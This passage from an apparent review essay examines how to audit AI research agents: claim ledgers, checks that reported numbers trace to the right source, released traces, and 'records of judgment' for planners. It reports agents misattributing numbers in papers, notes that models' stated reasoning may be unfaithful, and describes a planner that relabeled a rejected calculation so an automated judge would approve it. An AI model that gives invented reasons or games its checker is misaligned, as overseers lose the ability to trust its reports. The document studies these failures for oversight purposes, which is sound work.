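A claim ledger covers the next step, from the number to the conclusion. In ScientistCrew, agents list every claim the paper may make, with its evidence, scope and strength, and the agents that write the paper may use only those claims. After their audit found sentences that claimed too much, Nguyen and Bagci added a list of phrases for what the study had not tested, such as "linear classifiers" when it had tested only logistic regression. Code then rejects any sentence with a listed phrase unless the sentence cites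 other work, presents the phrase as a limitation or names what the study did test.

With this list, ScientistCrew's claim checker caught four of five overreaching sentences, up from three. The improvement is tiny and was measured on the same papers that had prompted the change, but the method addresses the right problem. A ledger for the variant run would list "harmless" as untested, because the run tested only stability.

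Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, used similar records to audit four systems, including The AI Scientist v2 and their own XCIENTIST. For each claim, they asked whether the cited source supported the idea, whether the code implemented it and whether the experiment supported the conclusion. Each answer was yes, no or impossible to tell. Their counts for The AI Scientist v2 add up to 122 checks, of which seven were confirmed mismatches and 51 could not be decided from the surviving records. XCIENTIST had three mismatches and 26 undecided cases in 362 checks.

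The systems therefore differ mainly in how much an auditor could find out, and one with thin records may be better or worse than it looks. In one project, XCIENTIST raised the score of a memory system for AI agents from 0.306 to 0.391. Some of the tests that remove one component at a time were missing, so XCIENTIST's records support a claim about the whole system but often not about which part helped.

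### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues show why confirming that a number exists in the agent's files isn't enough. They labeled 256 numbers in 18 papers that agents wrote for *Into the Unknown*. Of the 53 numbers without proper support, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else. Weighted to represent all the numbers in those papers, that share is 81 percent. In some cases, the agent reported a standard deviation as an average, or one run's result as the mean of several. One paper gave 1.57 as the factor by which a quantum circuit's overhead grew, but the only 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds.

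Simply searching the files for each number accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the words attached to it in the file:

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

Here C is the set of content words around the number in the paper, E is the set attached to the matching entry in the file, and s is the score. If C has six words, E has five and they share four, the two sets contain seven different words and s is 4 / (√7 × √6), or 0.62. An entry from a timer would probably share no words with a sentence about circuits and would score zero. To guard against chance matches, the program certifies a number only if s is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores of ten slightly altered versions of the number.

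The program certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were traceable to the right source. It certifies only about a quarter of all numbers, and most of the rest are also supported, so a missing certificate isn't evidence of an error. A language model given the same evidence accepted far more of the supported numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the program.

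Another approach is to have the agent write a short program, or recipe, that recomputes each number from the raw data. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) tested where in the writing process such a check helps. When the main writing agent had the check as an optional tool, as many planted errors survived as with no check. When the check ran automatically after every edit, the agent fixed all of them. Developers should probably make other kinds of record compulsory too. A recipe still can't show that it computes what the sentence means. For example, it might count 14 data series when the sentence is about 12 distinct ones.

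### What developers release

Outsiders can use these records only if developers publish them. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues counted what the developers of the 24 research systems in their sample had released:

| Released or disclosed | Systems |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| How results were selected | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Random seeds or traces | 9 of 24 (38%) |

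A trace records what an agent did in a particular run. Someone with only the code could run the agent again, but the planner might make different choices. Of the five sampled systems closest to laboratory science, only the chemistry agent ChemCrow had released seeds or traces. The survey counted what was available but didn't test whether the code still runs, so outsiders may be able to check results from a smaller share of systems than the counts suggest.

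Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require traces and code with any paper an AI system produces. That seems a reasonable minimum, since in their own experiment an auditor without these records did no better than chance.

### A record of judgment

These records all start from something the agent did or wrote. The variant run went wrong in what the planner decided against, and none of them requires the planner to record that. A record of judgment would add the alternatives the planner rejected, the conditions under which each tool is valid, a prediction made before the result, and what would change the conclusion.

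*Symposium* (Pratt, 2026) describes the closest existing design. When an agent publishes an argument, it has to state the claim, its scope, a verdict, the reasoning and the purpose, meaning the decision the argument should inform. The purpose matters because the same evidence can be good enough for choosing the next experiment but far too weak for advising a patient. The agent also lists its assumptions. Nobody can alter an entry later, so a correction appears as a new entry with an explanation. Pratt illustrates the design with synthetic records, so there is no evidence yet on how much it helps reviewers.

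The table fills in such a record for the variant case, as a careful planner might have. The details are invented.

| Entry | What the planner records | What a reviewer can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Asked: why does this variant cause disease? Investigated: does it destabilize the fold? | Would answering the second question answer the first? |
| Purpose | To choose the next laboratory experiment | Is anyone using the answer for a diagnosis? |
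| Alternatives rejected | Lost binding to a partner protein: no partner structure supplied. Damage to the active site: the swap is far from it. Effects at a distance: no suitable tool. | Is the list complete? Does a database have the partner's structure? |
| Validity domain | The stability predictor's developers tested it on single swaps in isolated proteins, with a typical error of 1 kcal/mol. It doesn't model partners. | Is this protein like the ones in those tests? |
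| Prediction | If instability causes the disease, the loss should be above 1 kcal/mol. A smaller loss will count against instability only. | Did the planner write this before the tool ran? |
| Conclusion | The predicted loss is 0.3 kcal/mol, so instability probably isn't the cause. Binding is untested. | Does this go beyond the prediction? |
| What would change it | A measured loss above 1 kcal/mol | Has anyone measured it? |

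The prediction entry is preregistration for a single tool call. The planner would have had to consider in advance what a small number could mean, which would have made it hard to write "harmless". About half of the disease-causing variants in Liao and Lehner's data also fall below the 1 kcal/mol cutoff, so a result below it raises the odds that a variant is benign by a factor of only about 1.8.

A scaffold could enforce the order of the entries, as DREAMS already blocks tool calls until the planner has given its reasons. If the choice is between methods of analysis, the record of alternatives could include a multiverse analysis. A reviewer would also know from the last entry where to look for contrary evidence. In Eulig's test under changed conditions, this has to be worked out without such an entry.

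The planner in the original example never thought of binding, so its list of alternatives would have been empty or left binding out. The record can't supply the missing idea, but it makes the gap much easier to see. A geneticist who reads "alternatives rejected: none" has an obvious question to ask, whereas one who reads a trace of correct calculations has no reason to stop. This works only if the reader knows enough to notice what is missing, and a list with two plausible but irrelevant alternatives could be worse than an empty one.

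A complete record also doesn't prove that the judgment was good. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) scored agents on whether they followed a checklist of recommended steps. In one task, the agents had to add up the points scored in a particular race by drivers older than 28. GPT-4.1-mini got the highest process score, 97 out of 100, but gave the wrong answer because it misidentified which drivers to count. GPT-4.1 scored 84 and answered correctly, though it did the final sum without the required tool. Both models are old, but newer ones can also follow the steps closely and get the wrong answer, or skip a step and get the right one. The checklist also had to come from someone who already knew the right steps.

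A record can also be too long for a person to review, as was the platinum study's graph of hundreds of tool calls. A record of judgment should therefore cover only the few decisions that could change the conclusion, such as the framing, the main choice of tool and the final inference.

### Written reasons that may not be the real ones

The most serious objection is that a planner can fill in every entry with convincing reasons that had nothing to do with its decision. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the process that produced its answer, even when the model has no incentive to deceive. Researchers typically show this by adding something to the prompt that shifts the answer, such as a hint, and finding that the explanation doesn't mention it. Written reasoning is often informative, but a reviewer can't assume that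 it is complete or that it caused the decision. Wang, Huang and colleagues likewise say they can't tell whether the settings DREAMS proposes come from physical reasoning, learned patterns or both.

Requiring reasons can also encourage a planner to write whatever will get approved. In the platinum study, a judge rejected a calculation labeled as production work because no earlier test had established the cutoff it used. The planner relabeled the calculation as a preliminary test, and the judge approved it. The new label may have been fair, since the result did go into a test, but the objection clearly prompted it. Pratt acknowledges that nothing guarantees agents will respect the intent of a required field.

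Much of the proposed record would be useful even if the planner's reasons were insincere. A reviewer could still check whether a tool's developers tested it on proteins like this one, whether the prediction came before the result, and whether the prediction held. They could also check whether a partner's structure exists without knowing why the planner skipped it. Readers of human papers similarly judge a chemist's evidence for a structure, even if the idea came from a lucky guess.

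The real reasons matter more when someone wants to know how the planner will behave next time. Suppose it skips testing for binding because stability calculations are common in its training data, but writes that it had no partner structure. A developer who believed this would add a database of partner structures and expect that to fix the problem. The developer can test the stated reason by supplying the structure and running the agent again several times. If it still tests only the fold, the missing structure wasn't the reason, or at least not the only one. Tests like this can rule out a false explanation, though they may not reveal the true one. They are practical for agents because repeated runs are inexpensive and no one has to read the model's internal computation.

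### Planners whose rules people could read

Some earlier AI science systems didn't have this problem, because people could inspect the rules that produced their decisions. DENDRAL began with a molecule's chemical formula and its mass spectrum, which shows the masses of the molecule's fragments. One part of the program generated every structure that the formula allowed. The formula C₄H₁₀O, for example, allows four alcohols and three ethers. The program then used chemists' rules about how different kinds of molecule break apart to eliminate structures that didn't fit the spectrum, and ranked the rest by how well their predicted fragments matched it.

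A chemist who disagreed with the answer could find and correct the rule that had eliminated the right structure. The stated reason was the real one, since the program had no other way to reject a structure. The program also generated candidates systematically, so it couldn't overlook one the way the variant planner overlooked binding, unless a chemist's rule wrongly excluded that candidate.

The robot scientist Adam extended this openness to experiments. It used a logical model of yeast metabolism to propose which genes encoded enzymes that had not yet been matched to a gene, then tested these candidates by growing strains that each lacked one gene. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues point out that systems in this line logged their hypotheses and the origin of each result in machine-readable form, so people could audit every claim. King's team reported in 2009 that Adam's record linked 6.6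 million measurements of yeast growth to the hypotheses and experiments behind them.

Both programs gave up much generality in return. DENDRAL could answer only one kind of question, which structure best explains a spectrum, and only for families of molecules whose behavior chemists had written down as rules. It couldn't decide that a different measurement would be more informative. Adam could consider only hypotheses its logical language could express, about an organism people had chosen and modeled for it. Neither could have taken the geneticist's question in ordinary English, searched the literature and chosen among hundreds of tools. The people who built the programs had already done most of the problem framing.

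Developers can recover part of this openness by giving a general planner a fixed list of possibilities for a common type of question. For a disease variant, the scaffold could require an entry for each of Liao and Lehner's three mechanisms: a damaged fold, a damaged active or binding site, and a disturbance from a distance. The planner would still decide how to test each one, but it couldn't leave out binding without recording the omission. Geneticists would have to write and update the list, and they could debate it in public. This is practical for questions that laboratories ask every week. A new kind of question would have no list, so a reviewer would have to rely on the alternatives the planner came up with.
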